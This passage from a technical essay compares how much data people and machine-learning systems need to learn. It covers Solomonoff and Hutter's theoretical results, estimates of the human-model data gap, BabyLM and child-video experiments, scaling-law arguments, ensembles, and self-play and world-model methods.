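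In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data that involve chance. It limits the squared difference between the probability that the method gives the next bit and the true probability, added up over an endless sequence of bits. The expected total is at most (ln 2 / 2) × *K*, or about 0.35*K*, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is at most about 347.

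With unlimited computing power, brute force could achieve high data efficiency using only a preference for short programs, without any special human way of thinking. This counts against the claim that no amount of power could substitute for the way people learn, at least when the task is prediction and a program can describe what is happening.

But no computer can carry out the whole method, because some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and no general test can identify all of them. Even a limited version needs an enormous amount of computation. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and a machine a billion times more powerful could only consider programs about 30 bits longer in the same time. The results also depend on the programming language, because a pattern with a short description in one language may need a long one in another. The choice of language can make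 a large difference after only a few examples, when people have their greatest advantage, although it matters little once there is enough data.

The other result is about solving problems. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single program that is almost as fast, on large enough inputs, as the best method that anyone could prove correct and fast. The user supplies an exact description of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. Hutter's program then does three things at once:

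- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for one that shows that another program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the input it has to solve.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, switching when it finds a better one.

For any program *p* that it could find in this way, the total time is at most:

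5 × *t*ₚ + *d*ₚ × (time to calculate *t*ₚ) + *c*ₚ

*t*ₚ is the proven limit on the running time of *p*, and *d*ₚ and *c*ₚ do not depend on the input. For example, given the usual school method for multiplying two tables of numbers, Hutter's program would eventually find Strassen's method, which takes about *n*^2.81 steps instead of *n*³ for tables with *n* rows and columns. For very large tables, Hutter's program would take at most about five times the proven limit for Strassen's method.

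However, *c*ₚ includes the steps needed to find the proof, and their number doubles with every extra bit of proof length. A proof of 1,000 bits, about the length of one short sentence, would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps to find. With a billion times more computing power, the program could find proofs only about 30 bits, or four letters, longer. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous" and adds that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. For example, nobody can give the program an exact description of a good essay or a successful scientific theory.

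### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn from data?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning to think like a person also requires this kind of exponential growth in computation. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The engineer must find a program below a certain size that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and the method does not have to succeed every time.

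The proof relies on a problem that computer scientists consider intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any computer to handle large cases. In this problem, someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether a short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A result clearly better than chance would show that the perfect program exists. Since the problem is intractable, the argument goes, no such learning method can exist.

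Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof is about the wrong examples. Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof assumes a method that can learn from almost any examples a computer could efficiently generate. These include answers scrambled by encryption, which nobody should expect a machine to learn. Human behaviour is much more structured; chess players, for example, mostly follow the rules.

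He points out that, by the same proof, it would be intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or brighter than average grey, even though this is easy to learn. A type of problem can be intractable in general even when many cases of it are easy, so a proof about human behaviour would have to show that learning that behaviour is one of the hard cases. It would also have to allow for the possibility that a learning method has built-in assumptions that suit the task.

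This objection is convincing. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn everything, but it does not show that human behaviour is impossible to learn. It also sets such a low standard for success that the errors of today's models are not strong evidence for its conclusion. Language models make many mistakes that people would not, but they predict human writing far better than chance. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like thinking is learnable in practice.

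In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If human language users arose through physical processes, and no efficient process could produce them, then their appearance on Earth was an extraordinarily unlikely accident. The alternative is that such problems are easier than most computer scientists believe. This is a reason to doubt that every way of building a human-like mind is intractable. The argument applies less to learning from examples of behaviour, since evolution did not work that way and had hundreds of millions of years.

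Guerzhoy also finds that many other arguments for fundamental limits on language models are really claims that the models could not learn the necessary skills from a feasible amount of data. These include some arguments that seem to be about what a computer can ever do.

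## How large the gap between human and machine learning is

Language models need more data to learn than people do, with estimates ranging from a few thousand times as much to about a million times. The size of this gap matters if many supposed limits on language models are limits on data.

### Words heard and tokens read

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so these figures are estimates. BabyLM, a yearly contest for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a round figure for what a child has encountered by age 13. That may be too high. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, notes that recordings of children under four suggest a few million words of adult speech a year, which would make tens of millions by age 12. *The data black hole at the center of AI*,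 by Patel, estimates about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour, heard or seen.

The totals for models are better known, at least for those whose developers publish them.

| Person | Model | Times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words by age 13 | Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion words | 14,000 |
| 100 million words by age 13 | Llama 3, 15 trillion tokens | 110,000 |
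| 100 million words by age 13 | Llama 4 Scout, 40 trillion tokens | 300,000 |
| 200 million tokens by adulthood | A model at 200 trillion tokens | 1 million |

The last row uses a figure from Patel's range for frontier models, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Piantadosi's estimate of a few thousand, the lowest in circulation, was a minimum.

Estimates of the gap vary mostly because they use different models, and partly because they use different children. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts children's early input at 10 to 100 million words and the models' at 1 to 10 trillion, so the ratio could be anywhere from 10,000 to a million. Loose arithmetic also adds to the variation. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times, but its own example, which compares Llama 3 with a 13-year-old, gives a ratio of more than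 100,000.

None of these ratios compares learners at equal skill. Piantadosi noted that much of a model's text goes toward learning things other than grammar, so the ratios probably overstate how much more text a model needs to learn what a child learns.

The gap is similarly large in games and robotics. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, learned from about 18 years of human games and then, by Knoche's estimate, played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year. According to Patel, a person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

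### Learning to drive

Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and others say 30 or a few dozen. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 20 to 50 hours of practice covers 600 to 1,500 miles. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles using its self-driving software under human supervision. If the teenager drives 1,000 miles, Waymo's total is 200,000 times as large and Tesla's is 10 million times.

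These totals are a better measure of how much the companies have driven than of how much driving their software needed. Many of the miles came after the cars could already drive, and the software learns little from an uneventful mile of motorway.

The teenager also has sixteen years of experience of moving about in the world. Patel says that even if all of it counts as training, the companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles would take about 330 million hours, or 3,800 times as long, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles would take 6.7 million hours, only about 76 times as long. Waymo falls within the range only if the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation also count.

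Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's mileage is unfair. In a comment on Knoche's essay, he proposes giving both learners the same history. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche replies that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but that such a program might also be too big for the computer in a car.

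This argument is better than the mileage figures, and it suggests that something is missing. But we can't use it to measure the gap, because nobody has run the test.

### Counting what children see

Children learn words while looking at, hearing and touching the things that the words describe. Yann LeCun, another founder of modern neural networks, has argued that this makes their data far larger than it seems. As Knoche reports, LeCun's estimate for a four-year-old, from a 2024 lecture, was:

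2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1,150 terabytes

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has processed 20 terabytes of data. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much.

Knoche corrects three of the inputs. Measurements on guinea-pig eyes suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure of 10 bytes. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so he counts the second eye as adding 20%, where LeCun counted it in full. The largest published training sets have also grown to 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes.

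With these corrections, LeCun's four-year-old has seen about 86 terabytes, almost exactly as much as the model has read. Knoche does the calculation for a 12-year-old and gets 300 terabytes, about four times as much as the text. Compressing the text to the information it actually contains raises the ratio to 15, but this leaves the child's visual data uncompressed. A child who spends an hour in the same kitchen receives nearly the same picture thousands of times, and Knoche acknowledges that his figure includes this repetition.

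Patel also counts the senses, but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would still leave frontier models with about a thousand times as much data. Patel and Knoche are measuring different things. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 tokens per waking second, or roughly 4,000 bits at two bytes a token, while Knoche's figure for the eyes is 12 million bits per second. Patel in effect assumes that almost everything the eyes send can be discarded without losing anything worth learning. Nobody knows how much of it the brain uses, so counting the senses could close the gap in quantity or leave models with a thousand times as much data.

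Blind people offer a test of whether the amount of data matters. In his comments on the essay, Byrnes says he thinks more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he did not double-check the figure. If he is right, a 12-year-old who has been blind from birth has taken in about 3 terabytes, less than a twentieth of what the model has read. He points out that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Branwen is more cautious in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, writing that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

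Byrnes adds that a fair count would also include the pictures that frontier models train on. Patel notes that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still develop general intelligence.

The weak point is the 99% figure. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch and the other senses might together double the total. If so, a blind child would still take in a great deal. Even so, the evidence from blind people makes it unlikely that how much children see explains why they learn efficiently.

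Some experience of a physical world could still make language easier to learn. In Knoche's example, a child who hears the word "zebra" while looking at one can already tell animals from other things and only has to attach a label. A model that has only read about zebras must work out what they are from the words that appear around "zebra".

Children also choose much of their experience, by exploring and asking questions. Branwen says this could in theory account for the whole gap, because a learner who always picks the most informative example needs far fewer examples. But he finds that what children choose to explore does not look nearly informative enough to explain it.

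### Evolution as earlier training

Another objection is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because the human brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, the trillions of tokens used to train a model should be compared with the amount of data involved in evolution, not the amount a child receives.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what training produces. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes. His figure allows one byte for each of the genome's 3 billion letters, but each letter needs only two bits because there are four possible letters. That gives the 750 megabytes in Byrnes's estimate, or one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The genome therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection, and people must learn most of what they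 know during their lives.

However, even a small genome can greatly reduce the amount of data a person needs to learn from, just as building a physical symmetry into a network does. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and a good loss function, but that each person still has to do the learning in their own lifetime.

Evolution probably explains part of the gap. That doesn't make the gap smaller for anyone trying to build an equally efficient machine, because they would still have to find the settings evolution arrived at. Knoche expects some of these, such as a drive to explore what is new, to be simple enough to rediscover. Others may take a lot of computing power to find, since evolution found them by trying out one lifetime after another.

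### What people know before they start

Adults who learn something quickly usually already know a lot that helps. Knoche describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues tried to stop people from using this knowledge. They used a simple video game with platforms, ladders, a key and things to avoid. People who had never seen the game finished it in under two minutes because they assumed that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and a key opens a door.

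The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept its rules. In some versions they replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks. In others they added blocks that did nothing, covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces would bear weight, made similar things look different, or turned the game on its side. Several of these changes slowed players substantially. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, players took more than 20 minutes. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves.

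Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program on a smaller, related game. Hiding the same kinds of clue hardly affected the program, because it had never used them, but it learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

The experiment shows that prior knowledge can make people at least ten times faster. The true effect must be larger, because even in the hardest version players still knew how to look at a screen and move in space, and expected objects to persist. But the effect would have to be much larger to explain the whole gap, because in the *Frostbite* comparison that Lake and his colleagues cited, the program had practised about 460 times as long as the people.

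A fairer comparison gives the machine prior knowledge too. Knoche writes that a trained language model will often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading the documentation once. Like Hinton, he concludes that much of the apparent inefficiency comes from comparing educated people with untrained networks. But the model acquired its prior knowledge from trillions of tokens, far more language than a child learns from, so part of the gap remains in that earlier stage of learning.

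### Models trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can avoid many of these arguments by training a model on about as many words as a child hears and seeing what it learns. The BabyLM competition has done this every year since 2023. In its two English categories, contestants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, with no more than ten passes through the text.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word category as of 8 September 2026.

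| Skill | Score from guessing | Scores of the ten entries |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 67 to 73% |
| Everyday physical common sense | 37.5% | 36 to 41% |
| Keeping track of objects that move | About 20% | 17 to 29% |

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar score on the contest's leaderboard in May was 80.75% for models trained on 100 million words. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best score on a test of basic world knowledge was 59.54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

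More text seems to help grammar first. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports that a model's grammar score rose from 69.6% to 74.3% when its training text grew from 10 million to 37 million words. Its world knowledge score stayed within a percentage point of chance, and it became slightly worse at keeping track of objects.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares these models with people, who score about 90% on the BLiMP grammar test. The best model in the paper, which won the 2024 contest, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, though the organisers had not yet limited how often a model could go through the text. If another tenfold increase added another five points, the model would match people at about 600 million words. Children reach adult-like grammar by the age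 of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. The model would therefore need around twelve times as many words as a child to learn the grammar in this test, a gap thousands of times smaller than the raw counts suggest.

That estimate extends a trend from two data points, and some failures don't show in the average. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on a child-sized amount of data barely beat guessing on how to form questions, the skill at issue in Chomsky's argument about "The dog that is barking is hungry". They did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. One 2025 experiment did get a network to learn the rule, but most models of this size have not learned it.

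The contest also gives the models some advantages over children. A child hears a sentence once, while a model may be trained on it ten times. The training text includes Wikipedia articles and film subtitles, and only about a tenth of the text used by the 2024 winner was speech addressed to children. On the other hand, the models get no pictures, conversation or pointing unless the contestants add them.

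Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on at most 100 million words came close to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on BLiMP, a test of grammar. So most of large models' training text isn't needed to learn this kind of grammar. But the small models fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Another group tested whether such models detect when a speaker is being irrelevant or saying too little, and the models did much worse than children.

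### Models trained on what real children heard

*Baby Scale* uses more realistic data than the contest does. Feng and colleagues used transcripts of videos recorded in the homes of 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained models on each family's speech separately, on mixtures, and on all of it together (about 2.8 million tokens). They repeated every training run five times.

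The best model trained on all the families' speech scored 67% on a grammar test that uses words children know, where guessing scores 50%. Models trained on a single family's speech averaged 55% to 58%. The correlation between the models' similarity scores for word meanings and people's judgements rose from about 0.05 for single families to at most 0.17 for all of them combined. On tests of world knowledge, the models did no better than guessing, whether they were trained on one family's speech or on all of it.

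This text was only about 2% of what a 13-year-old has heard, so the low scores are not surprising. The transcripts also leave out everything the children could see. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families could score several points apart, which suggests that the kind of talk matters as well as the amount. Models trained on child-adult conversations written by GPT-4 improved faster as the amount of text grew, but GPT-4 had learned to write them from far more text than any family produces.

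### Learning to see from a child's own videos

The most impressive results from training on only as much data as a child gets come from vision. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes BabyZWM, a model trained on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, which equals about three months of a child's waking experience.

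During training, the model is given one frame of video and a random tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the visible pieces of the second mainly provide information about how things have moved.

The researchers find where an object ends without human labels, by treating whatever moves together as one object. They shift one small patch of the object in the model's input and run the prediction again. If the patch is on the handle of a cup, the model predicts that the rest of the cup will move too, while the table stays still.

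BabyZWM reached these skills without further training:

- **Following motion.** It came close to systems trained on labelled examples when tracking points between two frames of real video.
- **Judging depth.** It was right more than 90% of the time about which of two points was further away, using a pair of images like the views from two eyes.
- **Separating objects.** It did about as well as several systems trained on a large labelled collection, but worse than the best one.
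- **Predicting simple physical events.** It scored close to 100% on most kinds of short scene in which a hand moves one or two objects.

A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most of these tasks. That is less than two weeks of experience at ten waking hours a day, although the family recorded it over nearly two years. Training also worked with a single pass through the videos, in roughly the order the child lived through them.

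The tests left out much of what children learn. Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, because the model looks at only two frames. They made only a preliminary check of whether the model takes an object's weight into account. The model also does not learn the names of things. They compared it with other computer systems, not with children, so it could still be worse than a toddler at the same tasks.

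The researchers had to supply some of the structure by designing the procedure that finds objects by nudging patches, and similar procedures for the other tasks. They suggest that evolution may have built comparable circuits into the brain. The training method also mattered. Versions that hid equal parts of both frames did substantially worse, and so did V-JEPA2, a leading video model, when the researchers trained it on the same children's videos. A better method closed much of the gap with no extra data, as Gu and Byrnes would expect.

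Ordinary experience may be enough for learning about space even without such a specialised design. In *Unique Lives, Shared World*, Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models on video from one person's camera. Thirty hours from a week of one person's life worked about as well as thirty hours of varied video from the web. The researchers tested only tasks such as estimating depth, and gave the models some extra training for each.

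### What remains of the gap

The gap therefore depends heavily on the skill. Models can already learn a lot about judging motion and depth from child-sized data. For common grammar, the gap may be around tenfold. Models trained on a child-sized amount of text still can't master world knowledge or the rarer rules of grammar, so the gap there is large, but nobody can quantify it.

Language models also need a lot of data before they can learn quickly. The BabyLM organisers looked into testing models on some tasks by prompting alone, without examples or further training. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that child-sized data is too little for robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the input. They cite research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 19 to 38 times as much language as a 13-year-old has heard, and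 13-year-olds routinely learn from a few examples. It is still a tiny fraction of the data used to train frontier models.

Patel's strongest point is that a trained model still needs far more data to learn each new skill than an educated adult does, even if the trillions of tokens in its initial training only make up for evolution and childhood. Firms that supply training data advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers and consultants to write examples of their routine work. A student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

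Knoche is also right that models can learn a notation at once from an example in the input. This works best when the new task is close to what the model already knows, and it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the lesson is lost afterwards unless someone supplies it again. Developers pay for thousands of examples when they want a lasting skill that customers can rely on. For such skills, the difference in practice attempts alone suggests a remaining gap of a hundred to a few thousand times, and neither evolution nor childhood experience accounts for it.

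## Whether computing power can replace data

A learner that needs a lot of data gains little from more computing power unless the data exist. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the compute spent on training language models grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3% a year. At those rates, compute would grow a millionfold in ten years and the supply of text by about a third. Developers would have to use the extra compute to learn more from the same text or to produce new data.

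### How much text a larger model saves

One way to spend more compute on the same text is to train a larger model. The Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, gives a rough idea of how much this helps:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is again the floor. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. DeepMind estimated the exponents as 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

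Patel uses this law in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that even an infinitely large model would not learn from as little data as a person. This answers a popular argument that a model 20 times larger than the leading ones might do so, because larger models learn more from each token and a model that size would match the brain. The brain has 100 trillion parameters if a synapse counts as one, and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion.

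His limit follows from the formula in a few steps. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so making the model 1% larger costs as much as adding 1% more text. If a developer has divided the compute in the best way, both changes must lower the loss equally. A 1% increase in *N* lowers the second term by about α%, and a 1% increase in *D* lowers the third by about β%, so:

α × *A* / *N*ᵅ = β × *B* / *D*ᵝ

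The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term, and together they are 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. Its data term can grow to 1.82 times what it was before the loss returns to its old level, which means that the text can shrink by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. A later re-analysis of DeepMind's experiments put the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the factor to about 7.

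Much of the saving in text comes from the first increases in model size. With the original exponents, a model 20 times larger needs about 4.5 times less text, and a model 1,000 times larger needs 7.3 times less. The raw word counts differ by a factor of thousands to a million, so a brain-sized model would barely narrow the gap. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

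Patel's calculation starts from a model of the best size for its compute, and many models are much smaller than that. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among models that use all their parameters for every token, the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla researchers used about 20. Developers accept this because small models are cheaper to run. If a model trained on 50 times the best amount of text for its size, then by the same formula an infinitely large model could match it with about 84 times less text. That is a much bigger reduction than Patel's, but most of it comes from reversing the decision to train a small model on so much text.

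### Does the formula hold when text is scarce?

The Chinchilla law describes models trained on plenty of text, most of it seen only once. Because it adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, it implies that doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 100 to 400 million tokens of text, which the models read many times. Extra text helped the larger models more, and a model that is too small cannot make use of it.

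They propose a law in which the two shortages affect each other. With *N* in billions of parameters and *U* in billions of different tokens, their fit is:

*L* = 0.31 + (39.3 / *N*^0.80 + 92.4 / *U*^0.70)^0.18

Xu and colleagues fitted both laws without the 400-million-token runs, then used each law to predict the results of those runs. The typical error was 0.006 for the new law and 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

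The new law lowers Patel's limit because extra parameters help less when text is the main shortage. Repeating his calculation with the new law gives a maximum saving of about 2.5 times, compared with 4.6 for the Chinchilla form fitted to the same runs. For a separate set of runs by Kim and colleagues, the figures are 1.7 and 2.1. Huang and colleagues fitted a different law that also links the two terms, and it gives about 5.

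All these fits come from small models, and the exact numbers could change at larger scales. But the known fault in the formula doesn't make the argument from brain size work. A stronger objection is that each formula describes one way of training, and developers can change how they train.

### Learning more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They first trained larger models and went through the text more often. Beyond a certain point, both changes made the models worse at predicting new text, because the models were memorising the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With ordinary training, a developer therefore could not even reach the data savings that the Chinchilla law predicts for very large models.

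Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. This makes it harder for the model to store details that appear only once. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it, each increase in model size tested improved the results. The researchers estimate that the loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the usual settings.

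The researchers did better still with an ensemble, averaging the predictions of several models that started from different random parameters. Together, three models of 300 million parameters beat the estimate for a single infinitely large one. This may be because each model learns different clues in the text, while a single model tends to rely on the first ones it learns.

An ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models would have an estimated loss of 3.17. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This estimate is extrapolated from several fitted curves, but an ensemble of five models that the researchers trained was 3.75 times as data-efficient as ordinary training. The advantage was similar at every amount of text up to 1.6 billion tokens.

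An ensemble takes a lot of computing power to run because every model in it has to make a prediction. Kim and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of eight models to generate new text, then trained a single small model on that text and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The gain was larger for a model that had already been trained on a lot of text. Kim and colleagues took a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained with standard settings on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. About half of the improvement over standard training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, and the rest came from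 the ensemble.

### A contest with almost unlimited computing power

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), from the research group Q Labs, is a public contest on the same question. Contestants get 100 million tokens, somewhat less language than a 13-year-old has heard, and the lowest loss on new text wins. One track has almost no limit on computing power. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

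The record kept improving, from a loss of 3.402 for the first entry in February to 3.001 for an entry on 23 April. That cut the perplexity from about 30 to about 20. The later entry ran for 68 hours on 32 H100 chips, about 350 times the chip time of the first. Contestants had also improved the network's design in the meantime, so extra compute was not the only cause.

A tenfold gain is impressive for a few weeks' work, but it only lets a model trained on about as much text as a child encounters match an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, which is still very little for a language model. This gain also can't be multiplied by the fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues found, because the contestants were already using heavy weight decay and ensembles.

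Q Labs thinks networks should be far larger. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person has about 500,000 synapses for every token of language, whereas the Chinchilla rule gives a model one parameter for every 20 tokens. The first ratio is ten million times the second.

One fitted scaling law adds a penalty for memorising repeated text and a credit for ensembles. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the predicted optimum is an ensemble with more than 300 parameters per token, or over 1.5 quadrillion in total. That is nearly 7,000 times as many as under the Chinchilla rule. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run of this size would be possible a little over three years after Grok 4.

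The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, as in Branwen's catapulting proposal, and the program saves a copy of the model at each low point. Averaging the copies' predictions gives an ensemble without extra training. Branwen hoped for a sudden change in how well a network generalises, while Q Labs measured a steady improvement in loss.

The recommended size is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, some with only 50 million tokens. A developer can use it to decide how to spend a given amount of compute on a given amount of text, but it is not evidence that a quadrillion-parameter network could learn from 200 million tokens what a person learns.

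### Latent feedback

Changing the network's design can also reduce the amount of text it needs for training. An ordinary transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, but the bottom layer starts on the next token without the top layer's result from the previous one. Latent feedback adds that result to the next token's input, so the network can use it from the first layer.

Huang and colleagues compared this design with ordinary transformers of the same size, tuning both carefully. The design uses about 20% more training compute per token, but at best it reached the same loss with 47% less text, or with 48% less compute. A law fitted to models with up to 271 million parameters predicted the losses of a model almost three times as large to within 0.3%.

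However, the saving shrinks as text becomes scarcer relative to the size of the model. With 12.5 different tokens per parameter, the two designs needed about the same amount of text, and latent feedback took 8% more compute when the budget allowed two passes. If synapses are compared to parameters, people have far less than one token per parameter. Latent feedback is useful for today's small, heavily trained models, but the results are no reason to expect it to help a model learn from as little text as a child hears. Huang and colleagues also found that a slightly larger ordinary transformer did a little better for the same training compute, although it would cost more to run.

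### Games that supply their own data

A machine doesn't need people to produce data if it can produce its own. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

Like AlphaGo, it combines a trained neural network with search, which usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search rated highest and the player who won. The program then plays better, so the computing power used for further games produces better training data.

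Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) cites the related program AlphaGo Zero as a clear case of the bitter lesson, because human games helped at first but pure self-play did better once there was enough compute. AlphaGo Zero's data efficiency was very poor if its 4.9 million games are counted as data, but this was unimportant in this case because brute-force computing could produce the games without human players.

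Self-play needs exact rules, so that the program can work out which position follows each move, and a definite result, so that it can determine who won. A wage negotiation has neither, because nobody can list everything the other side might say, and whether the deal was good may depend on events years later. A program that practised against copies of itself would become good at negotiating with those copies, which might behave nothing like a trade union.

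### Practice in a learned model of the world

If nobody can write down the rules, a program may be able to learn them from experience and then practise in its own simulation. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, does this with Atari games, using 100,000 steps of play in each game, or about two hours. The DeepMind program that Lake and his colleagues discussed practised *Frostbite* for 924 hours.

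EfficientZero V2 learns more from its two hours of experience in two ways. Before acting, it picks a few possible actions, predicts what would follow each, and runs more simulations of the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old experience with its latest network, which can learn things from it that an earlier version did not.

Researchers score these programs on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human tester. EfficientZero V2's median score was 1.29, so it did better than the tester on at least half the games. Its average was higher, at 2.43, because it far outscored the tester on some games. Two hours of real play can therefore be enough to outperform the tester if a program does a lot of computation on each moment of play.

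People still beat the program at some of the games, mainly those in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring any points. Prior knowledge gives people an idea of what to try. The program has to find the first reward by chance, and its simulation helps little before then because the program has no experience of the reward to learn from. More computing power would let it simulate more futures, but not ones that depend on a rule whose effects it has never encountered.

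Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned to play *Minecraft* entirely from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. It learned to predict how the picture would change, then practised in the simulation those predictions produced. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in the real game without having played it during training. Getting diamonds takes a long series of steps, from gathering wood to making tools and digging underground. An earlier approach that learned from recordings used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse.

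The program learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings showed which keys the players had pressed. Developers could perhaps use ordinary video in the same way, with a small amount of labelled experience to connect it to actions.

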